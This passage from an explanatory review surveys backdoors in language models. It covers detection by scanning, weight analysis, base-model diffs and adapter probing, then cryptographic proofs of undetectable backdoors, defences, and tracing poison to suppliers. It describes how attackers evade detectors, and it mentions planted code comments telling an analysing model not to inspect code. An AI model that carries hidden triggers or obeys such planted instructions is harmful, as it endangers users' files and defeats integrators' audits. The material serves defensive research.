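Jailbreaks also cause false alarms. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random token produced the feared behaviour 53% of the time. In a Qwen model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. A real trigger hardly stands out in such a model, and in one case it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that a second measurement, which uses the weights to measure how a candidate trigger affects the model's internal handling of the behaviour, removed most of these false leads. They also point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if the tester never finds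 a trigger.

Ordinary tests were also of some use. Some of the backdoors shifted the model's score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, by up to 10 points compared with a clean model trained on the same data. But an integrator would rarely have that clean model.

Triggers based on meaning remain difficult to find. One of the backdoors made the model disparage a particular public figure whenever he came up. It had no special trigger phrase, so a search through tokens would find it only if the tester already suspected that person. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training the poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger.

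### Reading the weights

Khilar's method examines only the suspect model's weights, whereas the methods described so far all run the model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect, which leaves everything that fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, these changes should have an unusually strong effect on how the early parts of the network process that token. The method therefore measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary.

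Ranking the tokens by this measurement alone doesn't work. Every fine-tune of the same base tends to affect the same tokens, and the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this by comparing each token with its own usual score:

adjusted score = (score in the suspect − average score in clean fine-tunes) ÷ usual variation among clean fine-tunes

The method discards punctuation and very short fragments, then selects the token with the highest adjusted score as the candidate trigger. In three cases where Khilar tried both the adjusted and raw scores, only the adjusted score found the trigger, and it did so every time. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model, which makes them easier to obtain.

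Khilar wrote down the whole procedure before running the final test, which prevented adjusting it to improve the results. The procedure identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two quite different model designs. The evidence is strongest for eight of these, whose triggers Khilar invented after settling every part of the procedure. Khilar had already used the other six triggers to help decide which layers of the network to read.

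In Khilar's own experiments, an attacker who knew the test could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The models were also tiny by current standards, with no more than about half a billion weights.

Another weight-based check suggests that the size of the base model and the adapter could be a serious problem. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how unevenly the changes were spread across the parts of an adapter. For a base model with 1.5 billion weights, this measure separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. For one with 7 billion, the probability that a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one fell from 1.00 to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Random differences between training runs had become larger than the effect of the poison. The alarm threshold also depended on the adapter's size. A threshold set on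 medium-sized adapters missed every poisoned adapter among smaller ones and flagged every clean adapter among larger ones.

### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

If the base model is available, a tester can also look for the planted behaviour itself. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested methods that compare a suspect model with its base by weights, output probabilities, or activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text). Each method turns the difference into a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning secretly taught a model to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

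The researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. One produced a fixed reply, two brought up whales, one complied with harmful requests, and one disparaged Elon Musk. They trained one of the five in two ways, which made six settings, and a stealthier version of each brought the total to 12. In 11 of the 12, the best method, which compares weights, ranked a revealing word in its top ten out of about 72,500.

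The researchers knew which words to look for, so this result is not a detection rate. In one of the whale tests, the best method's list began with "whale", but the rest of the top ten were single letters and words such as "the" and "for". An auditor who did not know about the backdoor would have to decide whether "whale" was significant.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were false. In one version of the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words of refusal ranked just as high in the control. A method designed to find the trigger also ranked it just as high in a control, where the trigger did nothing. Comparing a model with its base can show that fine-tuning taught it to notice a phrase, but the tester still has to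 check whether the phrase causes any harm. Without that check, an innocent fine-tuner whose data happened to contain the phrase could come under suspicion.

One kind of deliberate evasion also defeated the comparisons of activations and outputs. In one whale test, the best-ranked whale word in the output comparison fell from first place to 8,582nd. Another kind defeated the comparisons of weights, and no single method resisted both. Running several comparisons should help, although an attacker might try to combine the evasions.

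### Matching a clean model to the suspect

A tester who doesn't have the base model can use a different clean model as a stand-in. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect's ordinary processing without learning the hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a separate set of prompts and calculates:

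mismatch = total distance between the two models' activations, added up over all layers

A large mismatch means the suspect model is doing something the clean model did not learn from ordinary prompts. The researchers used prompts on 518 topics. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6.1 standard deviations above the average topic, and prompts expressing enthusiasm for other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither kind of prompt would activate the backdoor, but the two results give an auditor a good idea of the trigger.

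In all eight backdoored models, the relevant topics ranked well above chance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. For two of the eight, the clean model was a relative built from the same base as the suspect, so it did not have to be the suspect's ancestor. But when the researchers used a clean model from a different family, the scores for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. For one of these, a version of the ranking had no relevant topic in its top ten.

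The method is weakest when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related topics to reveal it. The memorisation scanner does best on such strings, so the two methods may complement each other. Haselhorst and colleagues' mismatch score ranked the one relevant text second among the 512 generated texts.

These numbers call for some caution because the researchers deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, and the models all had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights. Hiding a backdoor from the method made the backdoor much less reliable, but the researchers tested this on only one backdoor. The method produces a ranking for a person to interpret, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate to compare with the scanner's 87.8%.

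### Probing adapters

An adapter is a narrower target for testing than a whole model, because its page usually states its task. Lelle's adapters were built to label incoming prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. With 25 poisoned training examples, an adapter labelled every attack as harmless if the trigger came before it, but was still about 95% accurate on ordinary prompts.

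To find such adapters, Lelle put a range of phrases in front of prompts and recorded how often each phrase produced the attacker's preferred label. A high average rate over all the phrases suggests a backdoor that responds to many inputs. If one phrase's rate stands out from the rest, that suggests a narrower backdoor.

In a test on 34 adapters, the method separated poisoned from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases shared wording with the trigger. Without this overlap, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters, still with no false alarms. The same thresholds worked for a larger base model and for one from a different family, although the latter test covered only four adapters. Probing therefore transfers to other models better than Lelle's check of the weights.

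The choice of test phrases matters because the adapters learned specific words. One adapter that reacted to a citation of a particular technical standard also reacted to other standards in the same series 96% of the time, but to similar citations from other organisations only 17% of the time, so a tester can't cover all citations by trying one. When the trigger was longer and made of common words, looking for a phrase that stood out failed completely.

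Probing works well here because every prompt has a correct label and the harmful error is obvious. But a home assistant can do thousands of things, and the tester would have to decide in advance which ones to watch for.

### How much an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm depends on how common backdoors are, and nobody knows that. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 on a sharing site has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 87.8% of them and raises false alarms on 1% of clean models. If someone scans 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner catches about 88 of these. It also raises about 999 false alarms among the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are correct is:

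(0.001 × 0.878) ÷ (0.001 × 0.878 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

About 8% of the models the scanner flags have a backdoor. The scan is still useful, since a flagged model is about 80 times as likely to have a backdoor as a model picked at random. But a site that publicly accused the uploader of every flagged model would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no false alarms, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). At that rate, about 1 alarm in 230 would be correct in the example above. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

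Those models would also have to resemble the ones people actually upload. Khilar's detector at first flagged two of six clean models as backdoored because they were trained with an unusually low learning rate, and Khilar had to correct for this.

A tester can follow up an alarm by trying the candidate trigger on new prompts. This rules out some false alarms, but a generic jailbreak can also pass the check.

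Correctly detecting a backdoor does not show the integrator how to remove it. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) started with known triggers and found internal signals that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off some of the best signals rarely stopped the planted behaviour, though switching off others suppressed it. An integrator that can get another model would usually do better to reject the suspicious one.

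### What a clean scan allows an integrator to claim

With the same assumed figures, a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,100, but only if the scanner catches real backdoors as often as it caught those in the laboratory. If half of the backdoors in circulation were of kinds it could not detect, the chance after a clean scan would be about 1 in 1,800. Attackers can also download a published scanner, and they have a strong incentive to check their models against it before uploading them.

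The German company could therefore say that it ran a named version of the scanner on the exact file it shipped, that the scan found no backdoor, and that the same scanner had caught 36 of 41 test models with one particular backdoor. It could not say that its model has no backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, and some backdoors may be impossible for any detector to find. The company also could not say that the model is 87.8% likely to be clean, because that figure is the share of backdoored test models the scanner caught.

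The claim also applies only to the file that the company scanned. If anyone later fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model, the company would have to scan the new version, because such changes can activate a dormant backdoor. It would have to check the chat template separately. The company should state which methods it did not use and why, for example because it had no trusted base model. Otherwise, a customer who read only "passed a security scan" would not know that the company had never compared the model with an earlier version.

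## Could a backdoor be impossible to find?

Cryptographers have proved, under widely accepted assumptions, that an attacker can build a model with a backdoor that no practical test will reveal, including tests that nobody has invented yet. But the proofs depend on how the attacker plants the backdoor, and they don't cover ordinary poisoned data.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on held-out applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants. There is no single trigger phrase,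 because the key can turn any application into a triggered one and the alteration can differ each time.

To define undetectability, the researchers give a tester a model that is either clean or backdoored and ask which it is. The tester's success is its advantage over guessing:

advantage = | P(says "backdoored" when the model is backdoored) − P(says "backdoored" when it is clean) |

A tester's advantage is 0 if it guesses and 1 if it is perfect. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one over any such power as the key gets longer. The limit on running time matters because a tester with unlimited time could try every key. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion guesses per second would take about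 ten billion billion years.

The definition has a weaker and a stronger version, depending on the tester's access. A tester with *black-box* access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, like a company that uses a model over the internet. A tester with *white-box* access can also read the weights, like the German company in the home-assistant case, which makes it much harder to hide a backdoor from them.

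### A backdoor locked with a signature

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to show that an update is genuine. The signer makes signatures with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. Only the holder of the secret key can make a valid signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues take any existing model and add a signature check that runs beside it. The new model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message:

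output = the attacker's choice, if the signature is valid; the original model's output, otherwise

Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model handles them as it did before. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder signs the message and puts the signature in the other part of the input.

Suppose an efficient tester could find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. The two models differ only where the signature is valid, so the tester would have made a valid signature without the secret key. A secure signature scheme rules this out, so no such tester exists. For the same reason, the backdoor can't noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, because a tester would then find a difference just by trying ordinary inputs.

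The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, a property the researchers call non-replicability. If the home assistant had a backdoor like this, the German company could probably get a copy of the model to delete files again by feeding it the email that triggered the backdoor, but it could not use that email to work out which other emails would do the same.

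The researchers did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, so an integrator might notice it. An unexplained signature check would be a good reason to reject a model. Even after noticing the check, the integrator could not find an input that sets off the backdoor.

Retraining might not remove a backdoor either. The researchers prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but its weights don't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. This would protect a backdoor from later fine-tuning, although whoever did the fine-tuning would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

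### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a white-box result, but for a much narrower kind of model. In random-feature learning, the network's first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed, and training adjusts only how the model combines that layer's outputs. An honest trainer draws the random numbers from a known bell-shaped distribution, while the attacker draws them from one that contains a secret pattern. To tell the two apart, an efficient tester would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on similar ones.

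The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A client could demand proof of the algorithm and data and still receive a backdoored model, unless somebody also checked where the random numbers came from.

The proof needs a precise description of what a clean model looks like, and random-feature learning provides one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of an ordinary pre-trained model don't follow any known formula, so the proof has nothing to compare the backdoored weights with. The 2022 result covers only networks with one hidden layer and leaves open whether the backdoor would survive further training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a version built with standard numerical software to see how difficult the theory is to put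 into practice.

This backdoor is well hidden, but it gives its owner no special power. Anyone who sees one input before and after the owner alters it can trigger the backdoor on every other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that a person without the key can fool the model more effectively than the owner can with it.

Bogdanov and colleagues offer a stronger construction for networks with many layers. It requires the first layer to be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input, the later layers to roughly preserve distances, and the inputs to be whole numbers. For any input, the key holder can find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, which could, for example, help something harmful pass as harmless. Nobody else can find such a pair efficiently. Again, the attacker changes only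 how it generates the first layer's random numbers.

Here, even a tester with unlimited computing power does little better than guessing. If the first layer compresses *n* input values into *m*, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 values compressed into 100, that is about 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

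Clean models of this kind also contain such pairs, so finding one, even with unlimited computing power, would not prove that anyone had planted it. The difference in a backdoored model is that somebody knows how to find the pairs.

Today's language models don't meet the first requirement, because developers normally train the first layer along with the rest. But the theory is moving closer to the models people use. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another 2026 construction that hides backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, under different assumptions.

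### Obfuscated networks and language models

A company that wants to publish a model's weights without letting competitors learn how the model works could obfuscate it, rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand it. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove that obfuscation can hide a backdoor in almost any neural network, even from a tester who can read the weights.

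They use indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Suppose that the attacker adds a lock to the model. The lock contains a stored number, and it opens only for a secret that a public function turns into that number. The function turns secrets of λ bits into numbers of 2λ bits, so it can produce only a tiny share of the possible numbers. If the stored number is random, the chance that any secret opens the lock is at most:

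2^λ ÷ 2^(2λ) = 2^(−λ)

A model with a lock that nothing can open behaves exactly like the clean model, so no efficient tester can distinguish the two after obfuscation. The attacker's lock does open, because the number stored in it is the output of a pseudorandom generator run on the attacker's secret. No efficient tester can tell such an output from a random number, so none can tell the attacker's lock from one that never opens, or the backdoored model from the clean one.

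For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide the secret in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume such a method exists and leave building it to others.

The result covers far more models than the 2022 one, but it is far from practical. Cryptographers know how to achieve indistinguishability obfuscation in principle, but their methods are much too slow for this use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". The result also compares a backdoored model with a clean one that its developer has obfuscated in the same way. An integrator could avoid this particular danger by refusing obfuscated models.

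### Why poisoned data cannot hide a rule in the same way

The attackers in these proofs control the weights or the random numbers. Someone who supplies only training data controls less, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this difference is important.

Every backdoor has a trigger rule, *V*, where V(x) = 1 if the input *x* should set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 if it should not. If the rule is "the input contains this phrase", a defender who learns the phrase can block it. A broader rule could cover an unlimited number of inputs, so the attacker could make a new trigger each time the defender blocked one, and the defender would need the rule itself. The ideal rule for an attacker would be easy to install but impossible for a defender to work out.

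Kaneko considers attackers who install the rule only through labelled examples, which pair triggered inputs with the bad response and other inputs with a normal one. The attacker may run the training, but the model's design, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on *V*. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as those on which the attacker will later judge the backdoor.

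Let *S* be the attacker's labelled examples and Train(S) the model that results. Now define a second rule:

h(x) = 1 if Train(S) misbehaves on *x*, and 0 otherwise

This rule depends on *V* only through the examples in *S*. If the backdoor works well, *h* is almost the same as *V*. Let ε₁ be the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, and ε₀ the share of other inputs on which it goes off by mistake. Kaneko's lemma bounds how often the two rules disagree:

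P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ ε₁ × P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ × P(V(x) = 0) ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

For example, if 10% of inputs are triggers, and the backdoor fails to activate on 4% of those and activates on 1% of the rest, *h* is wrong on 1.3% of inputs (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.01).

When poisoned examples install a rule in a model, the training procedure has learned that rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and expect the same accuracy. The defender can therefore recover any rule that an efficient procedure can learn, with no more examples than the attacker used. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that no efficient procedure can learn, because poisoning can't install such a rule.

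Adding a secret key doesn't help. If the key is in the input or the standing instructions, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labelled examples, so the lemma applies.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the attacker chose a secret rule that made about half of all lists triggers. The simple version of the rule depended on one number in a secret position, while the hard version combined all 16 using secret multipliers, much as some encryption schemes do. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on as many labelled examples as the attacker had used, but trained it to answer yes or no instead of misbehaving.

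The table gives accuracy on new lists when the attacker used 10,000 triggered examples. For both sides, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

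Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect the simple one. With ten triggered examples neither side could learn it, and their accuracy rose together as the number grew. With the hard rule, neither side got anywhere at any number. (A list of 16 numbers is too short for full cryptographic strength, but the rule was hard enough to defeat this kind of training.)

The attacker's models had an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the hard rule's triggers without learning the rule itself. Kaneko counts this as a failed backdoor because it doesn't work on new triggers. A real attacker might still be satisfied, since destroying one customer's files takes only one working trigger.

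A second experiment used triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear together. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%, testing sample sizes that increased about threefold at each step. The attacker and the defender typically needed the same number or differed by one step, and the attacker never needed more. A third experiment tested three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. Average accuracy was 0.86 for the attacker and 0.84 for the defender on sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 on writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 on word statistics.

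### What the defender must already have

Kaneko assumes a defender who starts with labelled examples of triggered inputs, which in practice are the hardest thing to get. The German company has one email, far fewer than the dozens or hundreds of poisoned examples that Wen, Souly and their colleagues used. Kaneko accepts that access to the weights doesn't by itself give the defender representative triggers, and that an attacker can make triggers rare.

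The second experiment included a partial answer. Kaneko ran an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers, tried its suggestions on the model, and labelled each by whether the model misbehaved. For triggers of one or two strings, these labels were as good as the true ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. For ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing the bad response, which a company might not know before an incident.

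Recovering the rule is also a fairly limited achievement. It lets a defender tell whether a given input is a trigger, but a defender who knows what the misbehaviour looks like could often learn the same thing by running the suspect model on the input in isolation. Being able to recognise triggers doesn't necessarily mean being able to produce one, just as anyone can check a digital signature that only the key holder can make. Even an easy rule, such as the presence of a short phrase, can be learned only from examples that contain the phrase. Kaneko says the results don't cover detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger, or removing the behaviour, so they don't show that scanners will find poisoned models.

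The proof doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes into the weights or plants through the random numbers used in training. Nor does it cover backdoors that consult an outside service while the model runs, or training inputs that the attacker has optimised around a secret key. The last case matters because a data supplier chooses the inputs as well as the labels. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy this way, but the lemma doesn't rule one out.

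### Defending without finding the backdoor

A defender might recognise a trigger when it arrives, even if nobody can tell whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker picks a function, receives a random trigger, and changes the function's answer on that trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender then gets a function and one input, and must say whether the input is the trigger.

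One defence learns from the function's answers on random inputs, predicts its answer to the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the real answer differs. The random inputs will rarely include any for which the attacker changed the answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For general programs of reasonable size, they prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that obfuscation can defeat every efficient defender. Large neural networks can represent very general programs, so the guarantee for learnable functions may not extend to them. Kaneko thinks a data supplier can't exploit this because it never chooses the function directly.

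A defender can also try to remove the backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo *n*, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45 modulo 100 safely, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for three easier-to-trust results:

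1. 37 + 80, which gives 17.
2. 45 − 80, which gives 65.
3. 17 + 65, which gives 82, the correct answer.

The random number cancels out. Each step has a 15% chance of error, so at least 55% of attempts succeed, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right. The user never asks the program for 37 + 45 directly, so a fault on that sum does not affect the answer.

The researchers do something similar for models that predict a quantity. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, so it roughly follows a straight line in any direction. To get a safe prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a line with it, gets the model's predictions for those two, and extends the line to the suspicious input. Each of the two looks like a typical input, on which the model is usually accurate. The defender repeats this and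 takes the median. The number of predictions needed doesn't grow with the number of input values, but the errors do. With 100 input values, the guarantee for the basic version requires the model to be 2,000 times as accurate on typical inputs as the final prediction needs to be. A refined version does better if the errors in the true data are not malicious.

For some yes-or-no problems, including those a small decision tree can solve, the defender can produce a whole clean model, sometimes with less work than training a new one.

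These methods assume only one thing about the suspect model, that it is accurate on average, which the defender can test. But they assume much more about the problem. If the true answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them doesn't help the defender work out the others, and the methods offer no advantage over training a new model from scratch. Nobody has a simple formula for what a home assistant should do with an email, so these methods don't yet protect home assistants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

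An older defence is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed it in 2022. Averaging can cancel the effect of a small alteration to the input, but the defender must know roughly how large the alteration could be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it, for example by corrupting the model's answers on all nearby inputs.

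### Which suppliers can hide a backdoor best

In the home-assistant case, the dataset's pseudonymous author is the only outsider who supplies nothing but data. If the author relies on labelled examples, the trigger rule has to be one that ordinary training can learn, and the author has to hand over the examples that teach it. If the German company could still get the dataset the hobbyist used, it could search for replies that delete files and try to learn the rule from any of the attacker's examples it found.

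The base-model company, the hobbyist and the account that made the merge all supply weights, so they can write a rule directly into the model without any examples. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. They aimed to make a backdoor that nobody could trigger without the secret, even after reading every weight.

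People who supply neither data nor weights might also be able to plant a backdoor. The white-box constructions of 2022 and 2026 require control only over the random numbers, so a cloud service that runs the training, or whoever wrote its random-number software, might do it in a suitable kind of model.

An integrator that can afford to train its own model could therefore reduce its exposure by taking only data from strangers. A poisoned dataset could still create a backdoor that is very hard to find in practice. But the theorems about signatures and obfuscation would not support a supplier's argument in court that nobody could have discovered a backdoor that came from ordinary poisoned examples.

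## Can a backdoor be traced to the component that carried it?

Someone investigating an incident may have an input that triggers the backdoor, which is an advantage over someone scanning a model beforehand. In the home-assistant case, the German company has the email that arrived just before its customer's files disappeared. It can look for the component that makes the assistant respond to that email by deleting files.

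The company has to find the step or the training data that introduced the behaviour. It may also have to work out which models its product was built from, because whoever uploaded the merged model may not have said which models went into it.

### Testing each version

If every version of the model still exists, the company can set up a test computer with dummy files, give each version the email, and see whether it tries to delete anything. It should also try an ordinary email, in case a version deletes files regardless of what the email says. Each test needs repeating because a model's output is partly random. A backdoor that activates half the time would fail to activate in five tests in a row about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

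The earliest version that reacts suggests where the behaviour came from:

| What the tests find | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| The base model reacts | The base model's training and data |
| The base model is quiet, but the hobbyist's model reacts | The household dataset, or something else the hobbyist did |
| The other public model in the merge reacts | That model and its own ancestors |
| Only the merge reacts | The merging step, or a dormant backdoor in one of the source models |
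| Only the compressed merge reacts | The compression step, or a dormant backdoor in an earlier version |
| The package reacts only with the chat template it came with | The template |

If the hobbyist saved copies of the model during training, the company can narrow the search further by finding when the behaviour first appeared. It tests the middle copy, then the middle copy of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Ten tests are enough for about a thousand copies, if the behaviour stays once it appears. The poisoned examples would mostly come before that point in the training data, since a model usually has to see a number of them before it learns the behaviour.

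This procedure fails if nobody kept the versions. The account that made the merge uploaded only the compressed package, and the hobbyist may since have deleted the earlier model. The company could then say only that the behaviour entered somewhere between the base model and the package.

The procedure can also point to the wrong party, such as whoever merged the models, if the backdoor was dormant until the merge. Repeating the merge with different combinations of models can correct this, but only if the company can get those models. Similarly, a base model that can't yet use software tools might carry the backdoor and still be unable to delete a file.

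Finally, the hobbyist's model might be the first to react because the hobbyist trained it on someone else's poisoned dataset. Version testing can't distinguish this from a backdoor that the hobbyist planted. The company could check the dataset by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on the published version. If the new model also deletes files, the dataset is enough to explain the behaviour. The company would then need to find which examples caused it.

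### Tracing the behaviour to training examples

The most direct way to test whether a training example caused a backdoor is to retrain the model without it and try the trigger again. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take far too long, and it could give the wrong answer. If 20 poisoned examples teach the same behaviour, the backdoor will probably survive the removal of any one of them, so each would appear to have no effect.

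*Poison Forensics* (2022), by Shan and colleagues, was an early attempt to avoid retraining. It uses each training example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the weights. According to *UTrace* (2024), by Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, the method groups examples with similar gradients, then adjusts the model to approximately remove one group's influence. If the misbehaviour continues, the method rules that group out as the cause. It repeats this until it can't rule out any more.

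Forgetting a whole group helps only if that group contains all the relevant poison. Rose and colleagues show that this kind of method can fail badly when an attacker puts copies of the same poison in two people's datasets. Forgetting either dataset alone leaves the other copy in place, so neither person looks responsible.

UTrace, their own method, doesn't remove anything. They designed it for models that several data owners, such as hospitals, train together without showing each other their data. It gives every training example a score:

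example's score = sum over saved checkpoints of (learning rate × similarity between the example's gradient and the bad output's gradient)

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A high score means training on the example moved the weights in a direction that made the bad output more likely. A second copy of the example elsewhere doesn't lower the score. UTrace then averages each owner's highest scores, typically the top 32, because an average over the whole dataset would hide a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones.

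The main tests had ten data owners, of whom one to four were malicious. With the 2017 *BadNets* attack on an image classifier, UTrace identified at least 95% of the malicious owners and wrongly flagged no more than 0.02% of the innocent ones. A comparison method based on forgetting identified all the malicious owners but wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the innocent ones. When the researchers designed a backdoor to confuse the comparison method, UTrace still identified at least 95% of the malicious owners. The comparison method identified 22% in tests with one malicious owner and none in tests with four.

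UTrace did much worse against a stealthier backdoor, in which the attacker slightly altered pictures but labelled them correctly. It found 35% of malicious owners when there was one and fewer than 1% when there were four. The older approach found 79% and 9%. Failing to identify an owner is therefore weak evidence that the owner is innocent. Rose and colleagues were more concerned about false accusations, which could have legal consequences, and set the threshold for an accusation to limit them.

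All of these were small classifiers, and UTrace needs records that somebody has to save during training. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, say that companies training large models typically don't keep gradients. Their method, CodeTracer, needs only the fine-tuning data and one example of the harm. It is for models that complete programmers' code, and it works in three steps:

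1. A separate language model reads the request and the malicious code that the backdoored model produced. It writes a structured description of the security flaw, including ways someone might disguise it, and copies out the malicious fragment.
2. CodeTracer splits every training file into functions, which are self-contained pieces of code, and measures how closely each one resembles the malicious fragment. A file's score is that of its most similar function, so an attacker can't lower it by adding harmless functions to the file. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files.
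3. The language model reads each of these files alongside the description and decides whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. They tried eight published attacks with three security flaws, and two more attacks they designed to evade CodeTracer. In the main tests, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, compared with between 17% and 89% for *Poison Forensics*. The researchers think *Poison Forensics* failed because the poisoned code resembles ordinary code too closely to form a separate group. CodeTracer also missed very few poisoned files in the two evasion attacks, one of which added comments with instructions for the language model not to analyse the code.

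CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each main test. That is less than 0.1% of the clean files, but in the attacks with 20 poisoned files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. The flagged clean files probably contained the same insecure code, which real programmers also write without meaning harm. Narrowing 80,020 files to fewer than a hundred greatly helps a reviewer, but a flag alone is not enough reason to accuse a file's author.

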